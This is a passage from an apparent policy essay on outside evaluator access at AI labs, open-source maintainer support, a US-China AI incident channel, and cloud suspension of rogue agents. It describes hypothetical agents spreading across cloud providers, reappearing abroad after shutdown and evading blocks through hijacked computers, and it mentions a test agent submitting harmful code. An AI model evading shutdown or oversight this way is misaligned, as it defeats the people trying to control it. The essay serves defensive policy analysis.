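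Infobae reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that big banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. If METR's staff saw a dangerous test about to restart, they could warn Anthropic's managers but could not stop it.

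OpenAI has gone less far. On November 16 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. They may still be a first stage, as OpenAI's name for them suggests.

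METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, which few outsiders could do. But if the small group of qualified evaluators all depend on the same few developers for access, a dispute with one developer could do serious harm. Public funding and a legal right of access would make evaluators more independent.

#### Support for maintainers

Open-source maintainers can stop an attack before it reaches anyone else. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, one maintainer did this by refusing harmful code from a Mythos 5 agent. A tired volunteer with nobody to consult might have accepted it.

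PyPI already has some outside funding for security staff, and Germany has funded the upkeep of open-source software since 2022 through what is now its Sovereign Tech Agency. Some approved defenders also get access to advanced models, but these models can find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, so a maintainer may need a paid colleague more than additional reports of flaws.

Many users of the software need help as well. The Associated Press notes that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install fixes and build defences. To limit the damage from a swarm, a government could pay for staff to help these organisations directly. This would also help against ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if no swarm ever appeared.

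#### The US-China channel

If an agent spread between American and Chinese cloud companies, each government might suspect the other of having sent it. On September 25, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The governments planned another exchange by November.

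RAND's *Infinite Potential* supports the case for such a channel. In this exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to know who was responsible before they could decide how to deal with other countries. A channel would let one government tell the other that an attack was an accident, as OpenAI's was. The other government would need a reason to believe this, and technical evidence would be more convincing than a phone call. Sharing that evidence could reveal how each side monitors foreign networks, so officials should agree beforehand on what they can exchange.

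A channel also cannot switch off a server, so each government would still have to act against companies on its own territory, using whatever powers its law provides.

### The cost of making agents easier to stop

Customer checks could turn into surveillance of everyone who rents a computer. Thieves could steal the identity documents that a cloud company collects, and a government could demand its records to find critics or journalists. Checks could be limited to customers who rent enough AI chips to run a large model, which would exempt someone with a personal website. Cloud companies can also spot an unusual rise in a customer's computing use without reading the customer's files.

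A removal system would also give more power to companies that are already powerful. Some of the largest cloud companies develop AI models themselves and might have to decide whether to suspend a competitor's customers. Smaller suppliers could lose business if only the biggest companies could afford the required checks. These risks are good reasons to publish the rules for suspension, let customers appeal quickly, and make an emergency suspension expire unless a court or regulator confirms it. But cloud companies can already suspend customers under terms they wrote themselves, so the risks are a weaker reason to have no system.

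A mistaken shutdown may be the most likely harm. In November 2026, technical failures affected Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a technology contact's suggestion that superintelligence could be responsible. The report says he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. If officials had ordered cloud companies to disconnect suspected agents that week, they would have caused another outage.

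Emergency plans should require direct evidence before anyone disconnects a machine, such as a model running on it under a stolen account. The first step should also be easy to reverse, such as pausing a server without deleting its contents. Companies would be quicker to pause a suspicious server if the law protected them from lawsuits over honest mistakes, but customers would then need another way to recover their losses.

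Some countries and hosting companies will not take part in a joint response. Thickstun imagined a model being shut down in one place and reappearing in Russia, beyond the reach of those trying to stop it. Network operators elsewhere could block the machines it used, though this might also cut off innocent customers of the same host. The agent could try to get around the block through hijacked computers in other countries, but it would still have lost access to most large cloud companies, and each computer it hijacked would give another defender a chance to find it.
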